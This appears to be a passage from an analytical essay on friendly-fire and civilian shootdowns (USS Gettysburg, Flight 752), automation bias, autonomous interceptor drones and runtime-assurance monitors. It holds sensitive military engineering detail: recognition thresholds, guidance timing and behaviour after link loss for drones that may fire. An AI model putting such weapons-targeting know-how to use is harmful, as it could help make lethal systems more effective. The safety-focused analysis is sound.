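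If Eyer's sources are right, at least three people correctly identified the jet as friendly. One operator on the Gettysburg received a correct IFF reply from it before the ship reduced its radar coverage. Another recognised it by its radar signals and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck. Somebody on the carrier announced over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but only once and not forcefully enough for others to take notice.

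An objection is easy to lose in a control room where dozens of people are talking and missiles have been arriving for hours. A junior operator also has a reason to stay silent, because wrongly shouting "friendly" may help a missile hit the ship, while the blame for silence is shared with everyone else. One remedy is to give every operator a button that puts a hold on one track and shows the captain the reason. The captain could still override the hold, but only deliberately. The button would have to work independently of the computer that lost the other messages.

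The investigation found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. The officer on watch for the admiral did not react in time. The group worked by "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts without asking and a superior steps in only to forbid something. This has the same structure as automatic mode, with a captain in the computer's place, and it depends just as much on a supervisor who reacts in time.

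*Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports the investigation's conclusion that the captain's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong on the "totality of information" available to the crew. The investigation also found that he had little grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions beyond his control had constrained him. These findings are compatible because the crew as a whole had enough information to identify the jets, but the captain, who had the authority to fire, was not aware of it.

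A lack of joint training in the months before the accident explains much of what happened. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days because it lacked a ship to refuel the group. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident, and had rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea just three days before it. One official told investigators that with more than two days, the group could have found out what did not work and tried something else.

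WHRO reports that some of the sailors on watch had been on duty for more than nine hours. The watch had just changed, so the control room probably held some people who were tired and others who had just sat down, a poor combination for passing on a warning about faulty IFF.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame when he approved the report. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group, given the state of its equipment and training. Each fault had seemed tolerable, and nobody had considered them together. A ship could check its overall condition daily against a short list of the minimum it needs to fire at unidentified aircraft, for example that at least two of its three ways of recognising friends are working. Below that minimum, the crew would fire only at tracks that it had positively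 identified as hostile or that were about to hit a ship.

### Flight 752: a message that nobody received

The operator near Tehran had much less help than the captain of the Gettysburg. Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of General Qasem Soleimani, and its air defences were on high alert for a response. The civilian airport stayed open, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, took off at 6:12 a.m., almost an hour late.

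Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board published its final report in March 2021. It describes the following sequence of events at a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system that carries its radar, computer and missiles on one vehicle.

1. The crew moved the vehicle a short distance during the night and did not realign its system with north afterwards. Every direction on the operator's screen was then wrong by more than 100 degrees.
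2. Less than two minutes after the airliner took off, the operator detected it. It was climbing away from the airport to his south-east, but it appeared on the screen to be approaching from the south-west.
3. About 25 seconds later he reported the target over the military network. The coordination centre's recordings contain no such message.
4. He received no reply and about 20 seconds later fired the first missile, which exploded close to the aircraft.
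5. The target stayed on his screen, and about 30 seconds after the first launch he fired again.
6. The airliner crashed at 6:18.

The misalignment resembles the clock error at Dhahran in that the radar measured the airliner correctly, but the system then converted the measurement with a faulty reference. Patriot's error hid a real missile, while the Tor's error made an airliner appear to be off its normal departure route, so it looked like an intruder.

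Two simple checks could have revealed the error. Other airliners had taken off from the same airport that morning, and all of them should have appeared in the wrong place. A computer with the airport's position could have detected that a string of aircraft seemed to be taking off from empty countryside. The target was also climbing steadily like an airliner, whereas a cruise missile would normally stay low.

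It is unclear how much time the operator believed he had. Three days after the crash, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that operated the system, said the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The accident board's timings show about 45 seconds between detection and launch. The two figures may refer to different moments, as with the conflicting times given for the Tornado, but 45 seconds would have been enough to try a second channel.

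### Where Iran and Canada disagree

Many of the victims were citizens or residents of Canada, and the Canadian government set up its own forensic team. The team's report, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), agrees with Iran on what destroyed the aircraft. It also found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack or ordered it from above. It disagrees with Iran about why one operator was in a position to shoot the aircraft down.

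| | Iranian final report | Canadian forensic report |
|---|---|---|
| Main explanation | A chain of errors in one missile unit | Incompetence and recklessness among senior civilian and military officials |
| Misalignment and lost message | Explain why the operator saw a threat and had no guidance | Do not explain why the unit was so badly prepared, or why nothing else stopped it |
| Open airspace | Officials had assessed the risk and taken precautions, which failed because of an error nobody foresaw | Officials should have closed the airspace or warned the airlines |

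One precaution was that civilian controllers had to get the military's approval before an airliner started its engines. Flight 752 had that approval, so one part of the armed forces knew the aircraft was about to take off. Another part shot it down a few minutes later. A list of approved departures on the operator's screen would have helped, although the misalignment would still have made it hard to match the list with what he saw.

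Neither report is an ideal source, because Iran was investigating its own armed forces and the Canadian team had no access to the operator, the missile unit or the wreckage. The Canadian team relied on intelligence, public material and expert analysis, but its argument about the airspace does not depend on secret evidence. Closing the airport for a few hours would have protected all airliners from any mistake by a missile unit around Tehran, foreseen or not. Iran's precautions worked only if each unit identified its targets correctly.

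### What to do when no answer comes

According to the Iranian report, the operator could not reach the coordination centre and had no order to fire, and his instructions prohibited firing in that situation. This was the right default for a missile unit next to an open airport, but it was only a written rule, and the weapon could still fire without authorisation.

Every defence that asks for permission needs such a default, because in some attacks the answer will come too late. Without one, the person at the console has to invent a policy in a few seconds. Armed forces have standard terms for their general posture. According to Forces News, NATO's weapon control states range from "Weapons Hold", in which crews may fire only in self-defence or when ordered, to "Weapons Free", in which they may engage anything not positively identified as friendly. Eyer says the Gettysburg's orders that night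 were close to "Weapons Free". Under such orders, a friendly jet becomes a permitted target if a broken IFF set keeps its reply from getting through.

The right default depends on what else the silent object might be. Suppose that a missile that gets through would kill 10 people on average, and that q is the chance that the unidentified object is a missile. Firing saves more lives than holding fire only if

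q × 10 > (1 − q) × people aboard a friendly or civilian aircraft.

The kill probability does not appear, because it affects both sides equally.

| If it is not a missile, it is | People aboard | Fire only if the chance of a missile exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| An uncrewed drone | 0 | 0% |
| A two-seat fighter | 2 | 17% |
| An airliner like Flight 752 | 176 | 95% |

A single unexplained track beside a working airport will almost never be 95% likely to be hostile, but one far out at sea, in airspace that commanders have closed to friendly aircraft, may easily be more than 17% likely. One default for the whole battlefield will therefore be wrong somewhere. Commanders can set defaults by area and type of track before the attack. For example, the default could be to hold fire on anything climbing out of an airport, and to fire at anything fast and low that the radar has followed from the enemy's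 coast.

A default of holding fire also gives the enemy a reason to jam the radio. If every battery stops firing when it loses contact with headquarters, one jammer can disable the whole defence. That is a good argument for allowing self-defence against a clearly identified missile even without contact, but the exception has to be narrow, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was also acting in self-defence.

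The operator near Tehran also needed to know why he had no answer. Headquarters might have read his request and been about to refuse it, or it might never have received the request. The screen could show whether each request has been sent, received and opened. A test signal every few seconds would reveal a broken link long before the first target appeared, so the crew could switch to another radio or ask for instructions in advance.

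An interlock can enforce the default. The launcher could require a code from headquarters before firing at any target in a civilian corridor, with a separate, recorded action to override that requirement. If nobody replied, the operator could still fire against the rules, but would have to use the override instead of continuing the normal procedure.

Two incidents in 2026 confirm that people misidentify friendly aircraft, but neither is evidence about autonomous air defence. A Kuwaiti fighter reportedly shot down the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March. On 4 December an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to the American military command quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*.

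### How people use a machine's advice

The investigators also criticised the Gettysburg's crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's systems. Psychologists call this automation bias and have measured it in experiments since the 1990s. It leads people to miss problems because the computer did not flag them, or to follow the computer's advice even when other information contradicts it.

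In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students perform a simulated flying task that included watching several gauges. Half of them also had a computer that announced when a gauge needed attention. These students knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer was occasionally wrong. When the computer failed to announce a problem, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

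These figures give a rough idea of how accurate a computer's advice must be before it helps. Suppose people are right 97% of the time without advice, always right when the advice is right, and right 35% of the time when it is wrong. The advice must then be right more than 95% of the time to improve on people working alone. The threshold would be lower for a harder task, where unaided people make more mistakes, and identifying aircraft during a missile attack is much harder than reading a gauge.

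Experience does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave professional pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire. All the pilots who received it shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered seeing further signs of fire that had not been there. The crew of the Vincennes had similarly perceived a descending fighter while their instruments showed a climbing aircraft. People can therefore add false evidence to a mistake, whether or not a machine made it.

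In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman asked people to match friendly weapons with enemy targets under time pressure. Some computer aids only organised the relevant information, while others recommended a choice. Correct recommendations made people faster. But when the computer was wrong, people did worse with a recommendation than with organised information, particularly if the computer was right 80% of the time rather than 60%. People have less reason to check a more reliable aid, so they are more likely to miss its rare mistakes.

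People differ in how much they trust a computer's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or a computer. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust the computer. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so these effects may differ in size on a warship. But the pattern suggests that short training courses may teach people just enough to make them overconfident.

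### The Air Force trials: options in seconds

Software that advises people can also give them more time, by doing in seconds what takes a staff many minutes. In 2025 the US Air Force tested this in trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Military staff and software companies received the same simulated battle problems, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a new threat. The organisers compared how quickly people produced workable options with and without the software.

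| | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier trial, time | About 16 minutes for three options | About 10 seconds for ten options |
| Earlier trial, quality | Not reported as a percentage | Some options would not have worked |
| Third trial, time | About 19 minutes | Up to 90% less, or about 2 minutes |
| Third trial, workable options | 48% | 97% for the best software |

Major General Robert Claude, who described the earlier trial in September 2025, acknowledged that the software's fast plans were not always usable. It might, for example, choose a sensor unsuited to the weather. By the third trial, only 3% of the best software's options were unworkable, compared with 52% of the people's. This comparison somewhat favors the software because it sets the best of several programs against human options in general, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

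Suppose an officer needs 30 seconds to check each option and stops at the first workable one. With the software, the officer has options after 2 minutes and nearly always accepts the first, for a total of about two and a half minutes. Without it, the staff takes 19 minutes to produce options and the officer checks two on average, for a total of about 20 minutes. The software saves more than 17 minutes, and the officer could spend some of that time checking options much more carefully.

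Officers might not do so, however. If 97 out of 100 options are workable, an officer will see dozens of good ones in a row, and Rovira and colleagues' results suggest that people stop checking at that point. The organisers could test this by planting a few options with serious defects, such as a route through a friendly battery's field of fire, and counting how many the officers catch. A commander could also set a minimum checking time whenever the situation allows, so that faster software does not just speed up approval.

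The trials concerned plans that normally take a staff many minutes, whereas the captain of the Gettysburg and the operator near Tehran had to judge one track in minutes or less. Two minutes would have been too long for Flight 752, and neither man lacked options. Each needed a person or a computer to warn him that his picture of the situation was wrong. A computer could do that without recommending a shot or controlling the weapon. On the Gettysburg, it could have warned the new watch that IFF was unreliable and that the "unknown" tracks had appeared where friendly jets were due to land. Near Tehran, it could have compared the radar picture with the airport's position hours before the airliner took off, when the crew still had time to realign the system.

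## Interceptor drones that recognise their own targets

In Ukraine and the Gulf, small drones now destroy attack drones by ramming them or exploding beside them. In many of these interceptors, software steers the last part of the flight by recognising the target in a camera image. A person usually still chooses the target, although makers say a few systems need no operator once a crew has set them up. The software shortens the response time, but it can also fail in ways that Phalanx's fixed rules cannot, because it has learned from examples what a target looks like.

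### Why gun crews ran out of time

The usual target is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed propeller drone that Russia builds under the name Geran. *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences*, by Jack Watling of the British defence institute RUSI, describes how each side adapted. At first the Gerans flew too low for most radars to detect. Once, 75 of them attacked a Patriot battery one after another. The defenders shot down 73, but the attack damaged the battery.

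Ukraine then placed cheap acoustic sensors across the country and drove machine guns to positions along the drones' paths. This took about 50,000 people. Russia responded by flying its drones at up to 13,000 feet, out of the guns' reach, and Ukraine built interceptor drones that could climb high enough to reach them.

Jet engines have since made the attackers much faster. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that the time a gun crew has to react can fall from about a minute to as little as six seconds. A crew that needs 15 seconds to identify and authorise a target can't fire in six seconds.

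The interceptors are also cheap. UNITED24 Media, part of the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, puts their price at $3,000 to $5,000 each, while a Shahed can cost $100,000 and an interceptor missile several million.

The soldiers at Port Shuaiba, in the Gulf, had nothing to shoot drones with. Rozouvan reports in *US deployed more than 20 Merops C-UASs in CENTCOM for Iran operations* that the US military had Merops working in the region within two weeks of Iran's first counter-strikes, and that the Army bought 13,000 interceptors within about eight days of the war's start. Merops is an American system with a launcher, a ground station and an interceptor called Surveyor. The Army also connected extra radars to it, which a defence official called particularly helpful when several projectiles were in the air. Those radars may matter as much as the interceptors, since no sensor had detected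 the drone at Port Shuaiba.

Merops became a permanent Army programme in 142 days (Newdick, 2026, *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*). That is too short to test a camera in all four seasons, although Ukraine had used the system since 2024.

### What the software does and what the crew does

Bower and Martire (2026), in *Interceptor Training and Employment*, describe a course in Ukraine on the P1-SUN, an interceptor that a pilot flies by hand while a navigator directs the pilot to the target. The two American soldiers found it much harder to fly than an ordinary attack drone. Nearly half the class failed the entrance test, a simple obstacle course.

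Other systems give more of this work to software. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced one in June 2026, after a combat trial in the Kharkiv region. The operator watches targets on a screen, picks one and orders the attack. The drone then flies towards it, recognises the Shahed and homes in on it. RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони почали самостійно збивати "Шахеди" (відео перехоплення)* (2026) reports that the system automates 95% of the process. The remaining 5% includes the decision to attack, so the figure is a poor measure of how much control a person has.

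A hobby computer guides the upgraded Zirka interceptor, and the crew's main job is to manage the closing speed (Zoria, 2026, *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone*). Butterworth-Hayes's inventory for the trade site Unmanned Airspace collects makers' descriptions of dozens more. The table compares nine systems, including Skyhammer, a British jet-powered interceptor that Janes describes from its maker's account, and Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian machine-gun turret.

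| System | What the software does | What a person does | Whose description |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1-SUN | Little, in the version taught on the course | Flies, navigates and attacks | Bower and Martire |
| Zerov-8 | Finds, highlights and tracks the target | Flies and chooses the direction of approach | Maker |
| Zirka | Detects, tracks and steers to the target | Mostly manages closing speed | Zoria |
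| Drone tested near Kharkiv | Flies to the target, recognises it and homes in | Picks the target and orders the attack | Defence minister |
| BLAZE | Detects the target and locks on | Confirms before the drone attacks | Maker |
| Octopus | Steers the final approach | Not specified | RUSI |
| Skyhammer | Guides itself from launch | Not specified | Maker |
| Bagnet | Launches, navigates and hits the target | Nothing mentioned after set-up | Maker |
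| Sky Sentinel | Detects, tracks, aims and fires | Positions the gun and supplies radar data | Government platform |

Sky Sentinel comes closest to Phalanx's automatic mode. Kabachynskyi writes in *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones* that the turret does everything "on its own" once it receives radar data, and that any drone or missile approaching a city becomes a target. The article promotes the turret, for which the platform is seeking support. It establishes that the turret can fire without a person, but not that Ukrainian crews let it do so over a city.

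The drone tested near Kharkiv is semi-automatic. The operator approves a track on a map, but the drone attacks whatever its camera recognises when it arrives. At 300 kilometres an hour, a flight of 10 kilometres takes two minutes. By then another interceptor may be chasing the same Shahed, and both may appear in the camera's picture. The ground station can reduce the risk of the drone attacking the wrong one by sending it updated positions, and the drone can reject any object that is too far from the expected position or flying in the wrong direction.

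A person could also check the camera image before the final approach, if there is time. One maker says that its interceptor, the Bullet, can recognise targets at up to 600 metres. With that range and an interceptor speed of 300 kilometres an hour, the time from recognition to impact is:

| Target | Approach | Closing speed | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone, 200 km/h | From behind | 100 km/h | 22 s |
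| Propeller drone, 200 km/h | Head-on | 500 km/h | 4.3 s |
| Jet drone, 600 km/h | Head-on | 900 km/h | 2.4 s |
| Jet drone, 600 km/h | From behind | Never catches up | – |

When an interceptor chases a target from behind, an operator can look at the picture and call off the attack. An interceptor slower than a jet can only meet it head-on, which leaves 2.4 seconds to judge the image. Nobody can do that reliably, so people have to decide before the target appears on camera. In December 2026, Ukraine reported that an AI-guided interceptor had hit a Geran-5 jet drone head-on, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026).

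### When the radio link fails

A hand-flown interceptor depends on its radio link until impact. Jamming or the defence's own radio traffic can break that link. Bower and Martire report that only about six to eight drones can operate in one area before the usual video frequencies become seriously congested. If the pilot loses the video feed, the interceptor usually misses, and it may still carry a live explosive.

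Crews on the course learned to fly the drone back parallel to its take-off direction and to avoid people on the ground ahead, because the link or motor could fail during the approach. Bower and Martire want American units to standardise what a crew does after losing the link.

An interceptor that homes by itself can finish an attack without a link to its crew. The maker of the Bagnet interceptor says the drone needs neither radio nor satellite navigation to find and hit its target. Working without a link protects an interceptor from jamming but removes the crew's last chance to stop a mistake. On the F7 LITAVR, a Ukrainian interceptor, the operator confirms the target by eye and presses a button, and the drone then homes by itself. The pilot can still detonate it remotely, but only while the link works.

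Designers have to decide in advance what the drone does in silence, just as commanders have to decide what a missile crew does when headquarters does not answer. The safest choice depends on when the link fails:

| Moment of link loss | Safer default | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before a person has picked a target | Return, or come down in a chosen empty area | The attacker may get through |
| On the way to a chosen target | Continue only if the camera finds a matching object near the expected position | A rapidly turning target may escape |
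| After a person has confirmed the image | Continue the attack | Nobody can call it off |
| After a miss | Make the explosive safe and come down in a chosen empty area | Loses a second attempt |

A drone that broke off its attack whenever it lost contact would be easy to defeat, because an attacker could put a jammer on every tenth Shahed. Searching for a new target after every miss would make a drone harder to defeat but much more dangerous, since nobody would have approved the new target. The short public descriptions of Zerov-8, BLAZE and the drone tested near Kharkiv don't explain what happens when the drone loses contact or misses, so buyers should ask for a written answer.

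### Recognition without written rules

Engineers wrote Phalanx's three checks as explicit rules, so anyone who can read them can work out which objects will pass. After the Tornado shootdown, investigators could read Patriot's rules and see that they were too broad.

Developers train a recognition program on thousands of images, labelling which ones contain a Shahed. The program adjusts millions of numbers, which form a neural network, until its answers match the labels. The network then gives each new image scores, for example 0.93 for "Shahed" and 0.04 for "bird", and the weapon treats the object as a target if the Shahed score exceeds a threshold. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the same move from hand-written rules to training on data in military software that advises commanders. It argues that critics should name the exact system they mean, because a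 fault in one kind of system is often absent from another.

This method can make a defence safer because a camera can tell a slow drone from a light aircraft by its shape, whereas Phalanx's speed limits cannot separate them. But nobody can read a rule from the network's millions of numbers, so engineers have to test it to find its mistakes. For example, it may have learned to recognise Shaheds by the pale sky behind them instead of the outline of their wings.

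The score also can't be read as a probability, because a network can give 0.93 to a thousand objects of which only 700 are Shaheds. Engineers can measure this error on labelled images and correct the scores, but the correction holds only while the mixture of objects stays the same. That mixture now includes many friendly drones. Russia launched more than 5,300 drones and missiles in February 2026, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026), while Ukraine's interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties. If one sortie in ten brought another interceptor into the camera's view and the software mistook 2% of those interceptors for Shaheds, it would attack about 13 friendly drones a month.

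Losing 13 cheap drones would be tolerable if the wreckage hurt nobody, but the same error rate would be unacceptable with crewed aircraft in view. Bower and Martire call identifying friendly forces a difficult challenge, particularly when several teams defend overlapping areas. A small radio beacon could mark friendly drones, but a defence shouldn't treat a missing signal as proof that a drone is hostile, as the missing IFF replies on the Gettysburg show.

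Hitting a decoy is a less serious mistake, because it mainly wastes an interceptor. Of the 5,131 Shahed-type drones that Russia launched in December 2025, only 3,065, or about 60%, were strike drones, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026).

### Why the same drone may act differently next time

Crews may call an interceptor unpredictable for four different reasons. Unfamiliar scenes are probably the most dangerous of these, because the network still gives a score to a picture unlike anything in its training. The enemy can also choose the scene. RUSI reports that Russia has returned to flying low, where background clutter makes interception much harder than it is against open sky. Weather changes the picture too, and the U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) lists vulnerability to bad weather among the turret's limits.

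An average test result can hide poor performance in some conditions. Suppose a network recognises 95% of drones in clear weather and 60% in snow, and one test image in ten shows snow. The average will be 91.5%, but the network will miss 40% of drones when it snows. Developers should therefore report results separately for each season, background and time of day, and add images of the worst conditions to the training data. A crew can then switch to manual control in conditions where the network has tested badly. The crew may get no warning from the network during use, because it can give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

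Another problem is that a score close to the threshold can cross it between frames because of a slight change in light, for example from 0.79 to 0.81 when the threshold is 0.80. Even identical images can give slightly different scores, because chips that divide a sum among many processors may add the parts in a different order each time. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the last digits of the sum. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is lost in rounding. Adding the small numbers first gives 1.01.

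Developers can make the software run its calculations in a fixed order, which usually slows it down. They can also base the decision on more than one frame. For example, a bird whose score is close to the threshold might pass in half the frames, while a real Shahed passes in 95%.

| Rule | Bird accepted within ten frames | Shahed accepted within ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| One frame above the threshold is enough | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
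| At least eight of ten frames must be above it | 5.5% | 98.8% |

At 30 frames a second, the stricter rule takes a third of a second. In that time, a jet drone and an interceptor flying head-on get 83 metres closer to each other. The gain in practice would be smaller than in the table, because successive frames look alike and errors tend to recur from one frame to the next.

Computing time also varies. Most networks do the same number of calculations for every image, but later steps, such as sorting out overlapping detections, can take longer when many objects are in view. Recording video or handling radio messages at the same time may also slow a cheap computer. Delays are therefore likely to grow in a large raid, when they do the most harm.

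A constant delay does little harm because the guidance computer can predict the target's movement. If every image takes 50 milliseconds to process, the computer aims at where the target will be 50 milliseconds later. If one image takes 100 milliseconds instead, a Shahed crossing at 200 kilometres an hour will be 2.8 metres past the predicted position, which is more than its wingspan. A jet crossing at 600 kilometres an hour will be 8.3 metres past it.

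Marking each image with the exact time it was taken lets the computer correct for the actual delay. Designers can also reserve one processor core and a fixed share of memory for guidance, keep the image size constant and discard images that arrive too late. A modified operating system such as openEuler can shorten the longest delays.

Finally, some learned programs, called policies, are designed to give each possible action a probability and then pick one at random according to those probabilities. This helps in training, because the program discovers good actions it would not otherwise have tried, but it can be dangerous in combat. If a policy gives a 2% chance to a path over a village and picks a path once per flight, about 126 of 6,300 flights will go over the village. If the policy always chose the most probable path, none would, provided that the safe path had the highest probability.

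It is unclear whether any interceptor now in service uses such a policy. If one does, its designers can limit the random draw to equally safe paths and record each draw, as with a random choice of targets. They can also add a separate monitor that blocks forbidden actions.

### What the interception rates count

Ukrainian officials publish impressive figures, but they measure different things.

| Figure | Period | What it measures |
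|---|---|---|
| About 90% | March 2026 | Drones and missiles that all defences together stopped |
| 30% | End of winter 2026 | Share of destroyed drones that fell to interceptor drones |
| Over 70% | February 2026 | The same share for Shaheds around Kyiv |
| 68% | By the end of 2025 | Average success rate of interceptors, according to President Zelenskyy |
| Over 60% | Published January 2026 | "Mission success" |
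| 24% | February 2026 | Drones destroyed per interceptor sortie |

*Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) quotes the commander of Ukraine's unmanned air defences for the 30% figure. The figure of more than 60% is from *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), by Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council. The last row is calculated from figures in Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*, which reports that about 6,300 sorties destroyed more than 1,500 drones.

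The gap between 24% and more than 60% may come from sorties that never found a target, or from bad weather that month. If the higher rates count only interceptors that reached a target, both figures could be right. None of these figures separates hand-flown interceptors from those that home in on targets by themselves, so we can't tell from them how much the software helps.

The economic argument for interceptors holds even at the lowest success rate, 24%, at which the defence flies about 4.2 sorties for each drone it destroys. If it lost an interceptor on every sortie, destroying one drone would cost roughly $13,000 to $21,000, far less than the price of a Shahed.

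Claims for individual products deserve more caution. Charter97 (2025) reports an American general's estimate that Merops accounted for up to 40% of the Shaheds shot down in Ukraine. This is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian figure a few months later of 30% for all interceptor drones together. The Ukrainian figure also covers drones other than Shaheds, and the general may have meant particular areas, as shares vary widely from place to place.

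Interception rates also leave out harm on the ground. In February, about 4,800 sorties ended without destroying a drone. Many interceptors can land and fly again, but the totals do not record how many crashed, or where. If 1% came down on houses or roads, that would be 48 interceptors in a month, some carrying half a kilogram of explosive.

Successful interceptions also drop wreckage. On 24 March 2026 Ukraine shot down or jammed 541 of 556 drones, according to defence sources cited by Butterworth-Hayes. Butterworth-Hayes reports at least 40 people injured but does not separate those hurt by drones that got through from those hurt by falling debris. That distinction would help commanders decide where to intercept. A Shahed covers about 3.3 kilometres a minute, so a minute's delay can move the wreckage from a field into a suburb. RUSI notes that Gerans often cross hundreds of kilometres of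 Ukraine, which gives the defence some choice of where to intercept them.

Sky Sentinel creates a further risk because it fires ordinary bullets, which fall to the ground when they miss. The land-based Phalanx fires rounds that destroy themselves. The turret's engineers told Kabachynskyi that one millimetre of looseness in the mechanism can move the aim by several dozen metres at range, and that this looseness will be harder to avoid in mass production. According to the article, a city would need an estimated 10 to 30 turrets. Each would need firing sectors that keep its bullets away from homes, and the other turrets would have to cover the gaps those sectors leave.

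### Where the autonomy is worth the risk

The argument for self-guiding interceptors is strongest against a mass attack by jet drones under jamming. People have only seconds to respond, radio links fail, and half of a class of trainee pilots may lack the skill to start the course. Self-guidance also eases the shortage of radio channels, because the interceptor needs no continuous video link. Without self-guidance, a defence limited to eight hand-flown interceptors at a time could not stop 50 drones arriving together.

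Bower and Martire wrote in April 2026 that push-button interception was "economically and operationally divorced from reality" because it needed excellent radars, expensive cameras and computers, and "temperamental AI models". Cheap hardware, such as Zirka's hobby computer, has since weakened part of that argument, but their concerns about detection, friendly forces and coordination remain. In September 2026, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* still reported that AI could help drones recognise targets under jamming but could not fully replace the operator.

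Ukraine's experience is also a weak guide to safety elsewhere. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so an unknown object over its fields is very unlikely to be an airliner. American, Polish and Romanian soldiers demonstrated Merops in Poland in November 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *NATO allies demonstrate counter-UAS capability during live-fire demonstration in Poland* (2025). Over Poland or a Gulf port, the same interceptor may fly near airliners, police helicopters and hobby drones. A network trained on few examples of these objects may misclassify them, and a good combat record in Ukraine would not reveal this flaw.

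Over empty ground in closed airspace, commanders could let interceptors choose any drone that enters a marked area during a raid. Near an open airport or a town, a person should pick each target, and the interceptor should attack nothing else, even if it loses its link. If the warning is too short for a person to pick targets, closing the airspace early would protect airliners better than asking an operator to decide in six seconds.

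Recognition software can also help without steering a weapon. In *US Army tests AI-powered targeting system to counter drones in Middle East* (2026), The Express Tribune describes software that identifies hostile drones using existing optical and infrared sensors. A false alarm could send soldiers to a bunker unnecessarily, which is far less harmful than sending an interceptor at the wrong aircraft. At a site like Port Shuaiba, the threshold for sounding the alarm could therefore be much lower than for firing.

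## Limiting and testing software that may fire

A neural network's mistakes are hard to predict, and even written rules can be too broad, as Patriot's were in 2003. Engineers can still use such software with runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor overrides a complex controller when the controller is about to break a set limit. Runtime assurance has saved about a dozen fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. It is harder to apply to a weapon, because a monitor that blocks a shot may let a missile through.

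### A simple program that overrules a complex one

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, from Carnegie Mellon University. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories and armed forces to be able to install new software in a running system without risking a breakdown. Simplex has three parts:

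1. A complex controller does the normal work. Nobody has to prove that it is safe.
2. A simple controller does the same job less well, but engineers have checked it thoroughly.
3. A monitor examines each command from the complex controller. If the command could lead to a situation from which the simple controller cannot recover, the monitor hands control to the simple one.

Suppose a fast new sorting program may contain bugs. A checker reads its output, and if anything is out of order, an old, slow program sorts the list again. The final list is always correct, however bad the new program is. This works because checking a list is much easier than sorting it, and because a slow answer is still useful. But for a weapon, checking whether a track is hostile can be as hard as classifying it, and a late answer is useless.

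The monitor must also step in while recovery is still possible. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no braking can save it. The highest safe speed at any distance is

safe speed = √(2 × braking × distance).

The same calculation applies to a gun turning towards a forbidden sector. If it turns at 100 degrees per second and its motor can slow it by 500 degrees per second each second, it needs 100² ÷ (2 × 500) = 10 degrees to stop. A delay of 0.05 seconds in the monitor adds 5 degrees, so the monitor must be set to trigger braking 15 degrees before the edge of the sector. If the motor or gears might fail, the gun also needs a mechanical stop.

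### The system that pulls aircraft out of dives

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and the instructor shouted "two recover" three times over the radio. At about the third shout, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

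Auto GCAS uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain map. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. When that path, with a safety margin, touches the terrain, the system takes over. Once the aircraft is clear, the system returns control to the pilot, who is the complex controller in this case.

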